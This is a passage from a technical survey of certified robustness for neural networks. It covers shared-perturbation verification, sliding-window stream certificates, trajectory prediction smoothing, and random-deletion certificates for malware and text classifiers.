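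λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂ − ε‖λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂‖₁.

When the two images would need opposite changes to the same pixel, their coefficients partly cancel and the subtracted term shrinks. In the toy example, a₁ is +1, a₂ is −1 and both constants are 0.5. Putting all the weight on one input gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while equal weights give 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. For a real network, the verifier adjusts the slopes and weights together using gradient steps. Every permitted choice gives a valid bound, so the proof doesn't depend on finding the best one.

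The table gives certified worst-case accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random sets of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 images. Perturbation sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | ε | Separate perturbations | Shared, Zeng and colleagues | Shared, Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium, interval training | 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 |
| MNIST, large, certified training | 0.20 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 |
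| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small, interval training | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large, certified training | 3/255 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |

In two of the rows, sharing δ made a difference only when the verifier also chose the slopes jointly. The same method can bound other totals, such as the number of misread digits in a string. For one network reading 20 handwritten binary digits, all changed by the same distortion of up to 0.30, separate certificates gave an upper bound of 12 misread digits, and joint verification lowered it to 3.

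### How the cost grows

Exact verification of images that share a perturbation could need an integer variable for every ReLU in each image's copy of the network, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables. Both methods avoid this by computing linear bounds first. They then need about one integer variable per image and class, regardless of the network's size, or roughly 1,000 for 100 images and ten classes.

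Choosing slopes jointly takes extra computation. Each group of images could have its own best slopes, and 20 images form more than a million groups. Within a group, every combination of wrong classes is a separate problem, so ten images with nine wrong classes each would give about 3.5 billion problems. Banerjee and Singh first set aside the images that have individual certificates, which loses no precision, and then refine the limits only for small groups drawn from at most ten of the remaining images. For the large networks in the table, this took 7.6 seconds for 20 MNIST images and 11.9 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images, compared with less than two seconds for separate verification. The method does not scale to networks for ImageNet.

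A long stream has to be split into blocks, each with its own bound. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) proves that the average of these bounds is valid for the whole set, because the worst perturbation for the whole set can't cause more misclassifications in a block than the block's own worst perturbation. Smaller blocks take less computation but usually give a weaker bound, and blocks of one image give ordinary certified accuracy.

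### Training for a shared perturbation

Certified training normally minimises the average of each image's worst loss, so it penalises the network even for perturbations that harm only one image. This penalty lowers accuracy on clean images and adds little protection against a shared perturbation. Xu and Singh instead target perturbations that harm at least two images.

Finding that set exactly takes too much computation, so their method approximates it. For each image in a batch of five, an attack finds a harmful perturbation. The training procedure adds this perturbation only to the other four images, draws a small box around each result and propagates the box through the network with interval bounds. The loss penalises the network if any point in the box might be misclassified. When Xu and Singh also trained each image on its own perturbation, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255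 fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose by only 0.18 points.

They compared the method with SABR and TAPS, two leading training methods for per-input certificates. In the table, "clean" is the percentage accuracy without an attack, and "certified" is the percentage certified accuracy when each block of five images shares one perturbation.

| Dataset | ε | SABR: clean | SABR: certified | TAPS: clean | TAPS: certified | Xu and Singh: clean | Xu and Singh: certified |
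|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.23 | 98.37 | 99.19 | 98.65 | 99.27 | 98.41 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.75 | 95.37 | 98.53 | 95.24 | 99.04 | 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.24 | 65.38 | 79.76 | 66.62 | 83.45 | 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 52.38 | 41.57 | 52.82 | 40.90 | 63.12 | 39.88 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.85 | 21.53 | 28.98 | 24.71 | 35.62 | 26.27 |

The new method mostly improves clean accuracy, which rose by 10.3 points in the fourth row. Certified accuracy stayed within two points of the better of the two older methods. The new method takes about five times as long to train as SABR on CIFAR-10, and its training time grows with the square of the batch size. Training alone doesn't certify robustness, because the small boxes cover only part of the permitted perturbations. The certified figures come from Banerjee and Singh's verifier, which is run after training and took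 about 11 hours on the CIFAR-10 test set.

Without certified training, the gap between clean and certified accuracy is far wider. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the method of Shafahi and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 94.28% but a certified accuracy of 0.87%.

### Many predictions from one input

A related case is a model that makes many predictions from a single input, such as a label for every pixel of an image or every node of a graph. The adversary submits one altered input, and all the predictions are made from it. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of predictions that remain unchanged at the same time.

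The method relies on locality, meaning that each prediction depends on only part of the input, called its receptive field. Suppose a model labels ten separate regions of an image, each label depends only on its own region, and changing a label requires altering at least three pixels in that region. An adversary who may alter nine pixels can change any one of the labels, so certifying each label separately guarantees none of them. But nine pixels are enough to change at most three labels at once, so at least seven will hold.

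The general calculation starts from an existing certificate for each prediction, which gives the smallest number of changes at which it can no longer guarantee that prediction. An optimization program then distributes the adversary's total budget over the input so that as few predictions as possible stay below their limits, counting only the changes inside each prediction's receptive field. If the adversary can enlarge a receptive field, for instance by adding edges to a graph, the calculation uses the largest field the adversary could create. The program may use fractional values to save time, which can only lower the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same. On Citeseer, a graph of scientific papers and their citations, this calculation raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

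The gain is larger when the receptive fields overlap less. If every prediction depends on the whole input, the same changes count toward every prediction's limit, and the collective certificate is no better than the separate ones. The method also ignores the direction of a change. In the toy example, it would certify neither input, because both predictions depend on the same shift and a shift of 1 exceeds both limits. Linking the copies through δ certifies one of the two because it accounts for the opposite shifts needed to change their predictions.

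### If the attacker can change the perturbation

A shared perturbation is a realistic assumption when the attacker has to prepare it in advance or can't see the inputs. Xu and Singh argue that many attackers can't compute a new perturbation for each input in real time, and they cite attacks with camera stickers and with music that disrupts voice assistants. Banerjee and Singh add a case without an attacker, in which a faulty input device distorts every input in the same way. The mathematical model only approximates such cases, because it adds the same number to a pixel in every frame, whereas a semi-transparent sticker, for example, darkens a bright pixel more than a dark one.

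The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can vary the perturbation between inputs. In the toy example, alternating the perturbation between −1 and +1 as the inputs alternate lowers accuracy from one half to zero. Xu and Singh warn that their certificates could give "a false sense of security" where attacks on single inputs are feasible. A bound computed in blocks is safer because it still holds if the attacker changes the perturbation between blocks. If the perturbation changes within a block, only the images in that block with individual certificates are guaranteed to keep their labels.

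The guarantee also covers only the total number of predictions that will hold, so it doesn't identify which ones. An attacker who wants the camera to misread a particular stop sign can design the mark for that frame and ignore its effect on the others. Having to use the same perturbation on every frame doesn't restrict what the attacker can do to that one, so only a per-input certificate rules out the attack.

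## A sensor stream read through a sliding window

A fitness band that recognises whether its wearer is walking or lying down makes a prediction from a window of the last few seconds of motion data, then moves the window forward one step and repeats. Successive windows overlap, so each measurement is used in several predictions. A per-input certificate can still cover one window if the verifier treats the whole window as a single input. The certified radius then applies to the combined change to all the measurements in that window.

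The certificates of many windows can fail at once. Suppose each window holds ten items and has a certified radius of 0.9, and the adversary may change the items by 0.1 on average. If it changes every item by 0.1, the ℓ2 change to each window is about 0.32 and every certificate holds. If it instead changes every tenth item by 1.0 and leaves the rest alone, the average is the same, but every window contains a change of 1.0 and no certificate applies. This works because the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few items and each altered item enters ten predictions.

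Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) point out in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* that certificates derived for independent inputs may not hold for such a stream. They instead bound the model's average performance over the whole stream, and describe their result as the first attempt at a robustness certificate for streams.

### An average budget over independent inputs

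The proof extends an earlier one that also gives the adversary an average budget but assumes independent inputs. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversary change each image by a different amount, provided the average change is at most ε. The adversary can skip images that the model already misclassifies, or that would need a large change to be misclassified, and use more of its budget on easier ones.

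The defence is randomized smoothing without the vote. The model adds noise to each image once and classifies the noisy copy, so a prediction takes a single pass through the network. No individual prediction has a certificate, and the same photograph may receive different labels on two occasions. The guarantee concerns accuracy over the whole source of images:

accuracy under attack ≥ clean accuracy − ψ(ε),

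where both accuracies include the noise.

The function ψ comes from the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap. If two images are a distance d apart and both receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is

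ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1,

where erf is the Gauss error function. For σ = 0.4 and d = 0.1 this is about 0.10. A perturbation of that size can therefore lower the probability of any event by at most ten percentage points, including the event that the network labels the noisy image correctly.

ψ is also concave, which means that it rises more and more slowly as d grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function over many values is at most the function of their average. If the adversary changes some images a lot and others not at all, the average of ψ(d) is still at most ψ(ε), so no division of the budget can cause a larger loss.

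The theorem also covers changes without an adversary. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the original and changed sources of images, which is the smallest average distance that images have to move to turn one source into the other. Kumar and colleagues apply it to changes in colour, brightness and saturation by adding the noise to the settings of the transformation instead of the pixels. For changes of hue, the model rotates the colours of each image by a random angle. If any further rotation leaves the distribution of angles unchanged, the certified accuracy doesn't fall as the shift grows. A model that randomly picks one colour channel has a constant certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 under shifts that rescale the channels.

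Computing one such certificate for a whole distribution took about 25 seconds and 100,000 samples, roughly the number standard smoothing uses for a single image.

Because the bound applies in both directions, it also limits attempts to make published photographs useless as training data by perturbing them slightly. If a smoothed model trained on the perturbed photographs is accurate on other photographs perturbed in the same way, its accuracy on clean ones is at most ψ(ε) lower. In the experiment, the two accuracies stayed close, but the noise lowered both substantially.

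### The stream and the two adversaries

In the streaming version, items x₁, x₂, …, xₜ arrive one at a time, and at step i the model reads a window of the last w items. A score fᵢ between zero and one measures its performance at that step. For a classifier, fᵢ is one if the label is correct and zero otherwise. The overall performance is the average

Z = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ)/t.

The adversary sits between the stream and the model, knows all the model's parameters and tries to make Z as small as possible. The weaker of two threat models lets it alter each item once, when the item arrives. The altered version xᵢ′ then stays in every window that contains the item, and the budget is

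(1/t) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≤ ε.

An attacker who interferes with a sensor's signal can alter each measurement only once. The stronger threat model lets the adversary alter a measurement again in every window, so the same measurement can have w different altered versions. To do this, an attacker would need access to the memory that holds the device's recent measurements. The average size of the change over all wt versions must be at most ε, which gives the adversary w times the total budget. The adversary may also use the same version in every window, so a guarantee against this adversary also covers the weaker one.

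### The bound in four steps

The model again adds noise to the items and makes one prediction from the noisy window. If Z is its expected performance on the clean stream and Z_ε its lowest expected performance under attack, then

|Z − Z_ε| ≤ wψ(ε).

The proof for an adversary who alters each item once goes as follows.

1. Swap the items of a window one at a time. For a window of three, replace x₁ by x₁′, then x₂ by x₂′, then x₃ by x₃′. The total change in the expected score is at most the sum of the changes from the three swaps.
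2. Bound each swap. Only one item changes, so after averaging over the noise on the other two, the score depends only on the noisy version of that item. Its expected value lies between zero and one and can change by at most the total variation distance, ψ(d(xⱼ, xⱼ′)).
3. Add up the losses over the stream. Each item appears in at most w windows, so the average loss is at most w times the average of ψ(d(xⱼ, xⱼ′)).
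4. Apply Jensen's inequality. The average of ψ is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε).

If the adversary can alter each item again in every window, the item has w altered versions, but each version appears in only one window. These two changes cancel, so the bound stays the same.

The theorem's bound does not depend on the length of the stream, which is the main advantage of a limited window. Certificates for game-playing agents weaken as an episode gets longer, because the agents' decisions may depend on everything they have seen. A recurrent network that carries information forward indefinitely has no fixed window size w, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it.

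For small perturbations, ψ(ε) is close to 0.4ε/σ, so the bound on the loss in performance grows in proportion to both the window size and the perturbation budget. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.20 for a window of two items and 0.995 for a window of ten. With ten items, even a perfect model would be guaranteed a performance of only 0.005, which is almost vacuous.

### How tight the bound is

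Kumar and colleagues note that they have not proved their bound is tight. For Gaussian noise, applying the formula for ψ to the whole window can improve it. The ℓ2 change to a window is at most the sum of the changes to its items, and this sum averages at most wε over the stream. The loss is therefore at most ψ(wε), which is never larger than wψ(ε). The table compares the two bounds for σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1.

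| Items in the window | Loss by wψ(ε) | Loss by ψ(wε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.497 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.789 |
| 20 | 1.990 | 0.988 |

The improvement matters only for long windows. No further improvement is possible without more information about the model, because an adversary who alters every w-th item by wε reaches the bound. Suppose the score at each step is one if the noisy version of the altered item falls on the clean side of the midpoint between x and x′. For a window of ten items, with one changed by 1.0, the expected score drops from 0.894 to 0.106, a loss of about 0.789. Spreading the same budget evenly would change each window by only 0.32 and lower the expected score by at most 0.31.

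The standard smoothing bound also uses p, the probability of a correct answer without an attack. Kumar and colleagues compare this bound with their own for w = 1 and find a small gap in the range that matters. If p is 0.9 for every input and ε/σ is 0.25, the stream bound guarantees a performance of 0.80 and the standard bound 0.85.

Most of this gap comes from the stronger adversary. The figure of 0.85 assumes that every input changes by at most 0.25σ. An adversary with an average budget could change about 13% of the inputs by 1.9σ and leave the rest unchanged. By the standard formula, accuracy on the altered inputs could fall to 0.27, which lowers the overall accuracy to 0.82. So no valid guarantee against an average budget can exceed 0.82.

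Per-window certificates can also yield an average guarantee, but they need a vote over noisy copies of each window. A window loses its certificate only if the adversary changes it by at least the certified radius r. The changes to all t windows add up to at most wεt, so at most a fraction wε/r of the windows can lose their certificates. If σ is 0.4 and p is 0.99 in every window, r is 0.93. For w = 2 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is then 21.5%. With the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can prove, it would fall to about 13%, better than the 20% from a single noisy copy. To get this improvement, a device that makes four predictions a second would have to run its network 400,000 times a second.

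### Speech keywords and human activity

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on speech and motion-sensor streams. They made the speech streams by joining one-second recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine, putting stretches of noise such as running water between them, and adding noise behind the words. One model labels each window as one of the ten digits or as noise. A second model uses the motion-sensor readings to distinguish six human activities, such as standing and walking upstairs. Both models are small convolutional networks trained on noisy data.

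| | Speech keywords | Human activity |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements per second | 16,000 | 50 |
| One item | 4,000 values, a quarter of a second | 250 readings of 6 signals, 5 seconds |
| Window in the main experiments | 2 items, half a second | 2 items, 10 seconds |
| Scale of the data | Values from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Noise levels σ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |

The attack on unprotected models is greedy. At step j, the attacker's budget is jε minus the total size of its earlier changes. It tries 15 sizes within this budget, from small to large, and searches at each size for a change to the newest item that makes the model misclassify the window. It uses the smallest size that works. If none works, it leaves the item unchanged and keeps the budget for later. A second version alters whole windows, including items that it has attacked before.

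The certified performance stayed useful over a range of budgets, and in the plots it falls more slowly as the budget grows when there is more noise. For speech with w = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula subtracts 0.77 from the clean performance at σ = 0.1 but only 0.10 at σ = 0.8. But stronger noise makes the sounds harder to recognise, so the best noise level depends on ε. When the attacks targeted the smoothed models, performance always stayed above the certified level, though it came closer when the attacker could alter the same item again in every window.

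The certified perturbations are very small compared with the noise. For speech, noise with σ = 0.4 moves an item by about 25 in ℓ2 distance, roughly 250 times the average perturbation of 0.1. For human activity, the noise is at least four times as strong as the signal. At σ = 4, the certificate guarantees a loss of at most 0.20 for an average perturbation of 1.0 per item, or about 0.026 standard deviations per value if the adversary spreads it evenly.

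Shorter windows gave better certificates in both experiments. The theorem gives a smaller upper limit on the loss for a short window, but a particular model with a long window may still lose less. Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that models with smaller windows are provably more robust is therefore slightly stronger than the theorem supports. A short window also contains less information. With a window of two items, the speech model receives only half of a one-second recording at a time.

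Using separate windows instead of overlapping ones wouldn't strengthen the guarantee. An altered item would enter one prediction instead of w, but the system would make only 1/w as many predictions, so the adversary could still affect the same share of them.

### What an average loss permits

The failures may all occur consecutively, as with the camera system's 5% error rate. An average loss of 0.20 over 10,000 steps could come from 2,000 wrong predictions in a row, which in the speech experiment would be more than eight minutes of a 42-minute recording.

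An adversary could come fairly close to this within its budget. For ε = 0.1, the total budget over 10,000 steps is 1,000. Changing every second item by 2.0 would use all of it in 1,000 steps, or about four minutes. With σ = 0.4 and w = 2, the accuracy of a worst-case model that is otherwise right 99.4% of the time would fall to 0.6% during those four minutes. A real network might be much more accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

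The adversary could also concentrate the whole budget on one moment. Kumar and colleagues describe an attacker who waits until a trading algorithm is about to recommend a purchase or a car approaches a stop sign. In the speech experiment, each item has 4,000 values between 0 and 1, so no two items can be more than about 63 apart. A budget of 1,000 is therefore enough to replace 15 consecutive items, almost four seconds of sound, with anything the attacker chooses. The average over the stream would barely change, but no noise level that leaves speech recognisable could protect a command spoken in those four seconds. An operator who cares about single commands needs a limit on each item or window as well as the average.

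### An adversary who reacts to earlier outputs

The proof fixes two streams, x and x′, before the noise is drawn. A real attacker may choose the next perturbation after seeing the model's last output, which depends on noise the system has already drawn. Research on streaming algorithms, which compute statistics of data too large to store, treats these as separate cases. *Adversarially Robust Dense-Sparse Tradeoffs via Heavy-Hitters* (2024) contrasts the classical oblivious stream, whose data are fixed in advance, with one whose later items may depend on the algorithm's earlier outputs. In the game defined in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), the adversary chooses each new item after seeing all earlier items and responses.

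Whether the sliding-window bound covers such an adversary depends on when the system draws its noise. Suppose it draws new noise for all w items each time it reads a window. Earlier outputs are then independent of the noise in the current window. Given the history so far, the altered items are fixed before the system draws the new noise, so the four steps apply as before. Averaging over all possible histories gives the same bound, provided the adversary keeps to its budget in every run. The argument also holds for an adversary who alters old items again, and for the tighter bound ψ(wε).

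A system might instead add noise to each item once, when it arrives, and keep the noisy copy until the item leaves the window. An output then carries information about noise that will also affect the next prediction. The swap argument no longer works as written, because it requires the noise on the other items to be independent of the adversary's choices.

The chain rule for total variation closes this gap for an adversary who alters each item once. It states that the distance between two random sequences is at most the sum of the expected distances between their successive items, each conditional on the items before it. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) proves it for items from a finite set, and *Independent finite approximations for Bayesian nonparametric inference* (2020) proves a version for distributions with densities, which include Gaussian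 noise. Whatever the adversary has seen, it has to choose xⱼ′ before the system draws the noise for item j. Given the past, the clean and altered versions of that item are therefore at most ψ(d(xⱼ, xⱼ′)) apart. A window contributes at most w such terms, so steps 3 and 4 again give wψ(ε).

The rule does not help if the system reuses an item's noise across windows and the adversary can alter old items again. Suppose an item has the value 0.3 and its noise is +0.5, so the model reads 0.8. If earlier outputs have revealed the noise, an adversary can make the model read 0.7 in the next window by lowering the item by 0.1, so the noise offers no more protection than a known constant. Drawing new noise for every window prevents this and requires more random numbers but no additional passes through the network.

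With stored noise, the tighter bound needs a further argument even if the adversary alters each item only once, because the adversary can decide within a window how much to alter the next item. Results from differential privacy, which limits what an output can reveal about the data behind it, partly supply this argument. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) shows that a defence made of several Gaussian noise steps keeps the same certified radius when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses privacy filters, which also allow the strength of each step to depend on earlier results as long as the total stays below a limit fixed in advance. Both papers consider an adaptive defence against a fixed perturbation, but the same calculation should carry over to an adaptive adversary with a fixed limit per window, which an average budget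 over the whole stream does not provide.

All these arguments assume that the model's outputs don't affect the clean stream. If a car's steering determines what its camera records next, an attack that changes the steering also changes the later clean frames, so the attacked and unattacked runs no longer share a clean stream.

### Time series and trajectory prediction since 2023

Later work on time series has mostly returned to certifying single inputs. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) certifies classifiers that label a whole series, and *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) applies the standard radius σΦ⁻¹(p) to a series treated as one input. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) changes the threat model for anomaly detection by measuring perturbations with dynamic time warping,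 a distance that lets one series stretch or compress in time to match another.

Trajectory prediction is closer to the sliding window. A self-driving car observes a pedestrian's last few positions, forecasts the next ones and repeats this as new positions arrive. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) certifies each forecast separately. The method adds noise to the nine observed positions 100 times, removes part of the noise with a filter and runs the predictor on each copy. Because the outputs are positions instead of classes, it combines them by taking the median of each predicted coordinate instead of a majority vote.

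If an attacker moves the input by at most R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original forecasts, Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ). For R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Increasing σ to 0.4 narrows the range to between the 40th and 60th percentiles but makes the forecasts less accurate. The table gives the distance in metres between the last predicted position and the true one. The certified error is the largest that the proof allows. The last column gives the share of cases in which another person stands inside the certified region around the forecast.

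| Predictor | Error without smoothing | Error with smoothing | Certified error | Collision rate with smoothing | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, and computing a forecast for the next 4.8 seconds takes less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card. But in about half of the cases, the certified regions are wide enough to include another pedestrian. A planner that avoided every such region would often have to brake for collisions that the ordinary forecast doesn't predict. The regions grow further if the certificate also covers changes to the other people in the scene. For EqMotion, the half-width at the last step rose from 0.99 to 1.21 metres.

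*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the forecast into a yes-or-no question so that the usual radius applies. A forecast is safe if its average distance from the pedestrian's true path is at most a set threshold. In the main test on walking pedestrians, the threshold is two metres. In the radius formula, p is then the probability that a noisy copy of the input leads to a safe forecast. One version of the certificate considers only the best of 20 forecasts, and the other requires the model's whole range of forecasts to be safe. For one pedestrian and σ = 0.3, the stricter version gave two predictors a radius of 0.73 metres, close to the largest radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify. Two other predictors received no certificate at the two-metre threshold, but had radii of 0.25 and 0.17 metres at a three-metre threshold.

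Two metres is a loose standard, since the unsmoothed predictors have average errors of 0.21 to 0.29 metres on this data when only the best of 20 forecasts counts. The procedure also needs the true future path to check whether a forecast is safe, so it can evaluate a predictor on recorded walks, but a car can't use it to certify a forecast while driving.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, test the defence but give no certificate. They believed that nobody had applied smoothing to trajectory prediction, although Bahari and colleagues had done so two years earlier. Their attacks change a vehicle's past steering and acceleration while keeping its path physically possible. On data from German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised one predictor's average error from 0.12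 to 4.99 metres. Training the predictor with noise on the vehicle's controls, then averaging 20 forecasts made with the same noise, reduced this error to 0.49 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 metres. On data from a driving simulator, smoothing barely helped the same predictor, and some noise settings increased its errors under attack.

None of these three papers bounds the average performance of a predictor that runs repeatedly on overlapping windows. The sliding-window theorem could give such a bound if each step scored one for a safe forecast and zero otherwise. If the predictor observes eight positions, as in TrajRS, the noise is 0.4 metres and the average perturbation is 0.1 metres per position, the share of safe forecasts could fall by up to 0.80, or 0.68 by the tighter formula. Keeping the loss below 0.16 would require an average perturbation of no more than about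 0.02 metres.

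## A whole sequence certified as one input: text, program files and recurrent networks

Some systems, such as virus scanners reading program files and spam filters reading emails, can read a whole sequence before making a single prediction about it. A verifier can then treat the sequence as one input. The certificate keeps its usual form, and the dependence between steps needs no separate argument because the input contains every step. The remaining problems are how to define the size of a change to a sequence and how to keep the bounds useful when the sequence is long.

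### Counting edits

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms compare two inputs position by position, so both inputs need the same length and numerical values. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out in *RS-Del* (2023) that program files and texts don't meet these requirements. A byte can't change by 0.07, and files vary in length. The Hamming distance, which counts the positions that differ, avoids fractions but still depends on alignment. Inserting an X at the front of ABCDEFGH and deleting the last letter gives XABCDEFG, which differs from the original in all eight positions after only two changes.

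The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. One deletion turns "cart" into "cat", and one substitution turns "cat" into "cut". A certificate with radius r covers every sequence within r edits of the input, wherever the adversary makes them. For a 10-kilobyte file and a radius of 128, that is more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files.

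### Smoothing by random deletion

Gaussian noise makes no sense for bytes or words, so RS-Del deletes elements at random instead:

1. Delete each element of the sequence with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Run the base classifier on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times, return the most common label and find a lower bound p on its probability, as with Gaussian noise.
4. Certify the largest whole number r for which p − 1 + qʳ is at least one half.

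Suppose the adversary substitutes r elements. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the clean sequence. Otherwise at least one altered element survives, and in the worst case the classifier returns a different label. The probability of the original label can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ.

Similar reasoning covers insertions and deletions. Random deletion may remove everything that the adversary inserted, or may remove from the clean sequence exactly what the adversary deleted. Neither insertions nor deletions can do more damage than the same number of substitutions, so random deletion alone protects against all three. The general proof matches shortened copies of the two sequences through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both. Huang and colleagues found the exact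 worst-case calculation intractable for edit distance, so they used a bound that isn't tight.

The method was tested on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program and classifies it as harmless or malicious. The table gives the results for one collection of Windows programs. The last column follows from step 4 with p = 1.

| Deletion rate q | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest radius the formula allows |
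|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median radius is at or near its ceiling in every row, so the deletion rate limits these certificates more than the network's confidence does. Even at a rate of 99.5%, which shrinks a file of 250,000 bytes to about 1,250, a network trained on such shortened files classifies 96.5% of the files correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%, with on the order of a thousand network runs per file. Deletion reduced accuracy more on a second collection, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a rate of 99%.

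A certificate covering 128 bytes is large enough for some attacks but too small for others. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a smaller edit than the certificate covers. But the median radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a file's length. The paper also tried six published attacks without limiting their edits, and four went well beyond the certifiable distance. Smoothing gave the lowest success rate for four of the six attacks, which is encouraging but does not prove that it would resist other attacks.

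A designer can also treat the two classes differently. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with the same accuracy, by lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. By their formula, this means flagging a file when only about 5% of its shortened copies look malicious. This leaves harmless files with a radius of about ten bytes, but few attackers want a harmless file flagged.

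Two texts can be a small edit distance apart and still have different correct labels, which more computation can't fix. One substitution turns "He likes cat" into "He hates cat" and changes the correct sentiment label, so a certificate of radius 1 for the first sentence would guarantee a wrong answer on the second. This is less of a problem for long documents, since a single word rarely determines their topic.

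### Deleting more from longer texts

With one deletion rate for all inputs, a short review may lose nearly all its words while a long article retains more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length n of the text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their experiments the rate is

q(n) = max(q₀, 1 − k/n),

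where q₀ is a minimum rate and k is set so that a text of average length receives exactly q₀. If q₀ is 0.9 and the average length is 200 tokens, k is 20. A text of 1,000 tokens then has a deletion rate of 0.98, and about 20 tokens survive, as they do from a text of 200.

For substitutions, which leave the length unchanged, the earlier formula still approximates the gain. A rate of 0.9 allows at most 6 edits whatever the length, whereas 0.98 allows 34. For texts longer than average, the maximum grows in proportion to length, at roughly 0.69n/k edits, or 3.5% of the tokens in this example.

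An adversary who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the deletion rate, so the altered text belongs to a differently smoothed classifier. Noise levels tuned to each image caused the same problem for Gaussian smoothing. Here the rate depends only on the length, and r edits can change the length by at most r, which leaves few cases to check. For each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r, the procedure does the following:

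1. Compute the altered length and its deletion rate.
2. Consider the shortened copies that both texts can produce. The ratio between a copy's two probabilities depends only on the number of tokens that survive.
3. Assume the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote, which assigns the original label to the copies whose probability falls most after the edit. This gives a lower limit on that label's new probability.
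4. Find an upper limit for the runner-up in the same way and compare the two.

The radius is valid if the original label wins for every combination. For r = 34 there are 630 combinations, and checking them doesn't require running the network. If the rate depended on the words themselves, the check would mean searching through all neighbouring texts.

Changing the deletion rate does little harm because the mean number of surviving tokens stays almost the same. Adding one token to a text of 1,000 raises the rate from 0.98 to 0.98002, and the mean remains 20. Gaussian noise levels for images, by contrast, can vary only very slightly.

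A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses the training data to find the best number of tokens to keep for each group. Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on four tasks: rating Yelp reviews on a five-point scale, detecting spam in SpamAssassin emails, judging the sentiment of IMDB film reviews and recognising unreliable news in the LUN dataset. They used 1,000 shortened copies for each prediction and 4,000 for each certificate.

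Accuracy without an attack was at most two percentage points lower than with a fixed deletion rate or an older method that masks words, and the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger on average. The gains were largest for long texts. On Yelp, where most reviews are short, results were mixed for the shorter half of reviews and clearly better for the longest quarter.

The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts inside the certified region. For a 500-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each additional edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million, so an increase of that size corresponds to only four or five more edits.

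### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read. At step t it computes

hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b),

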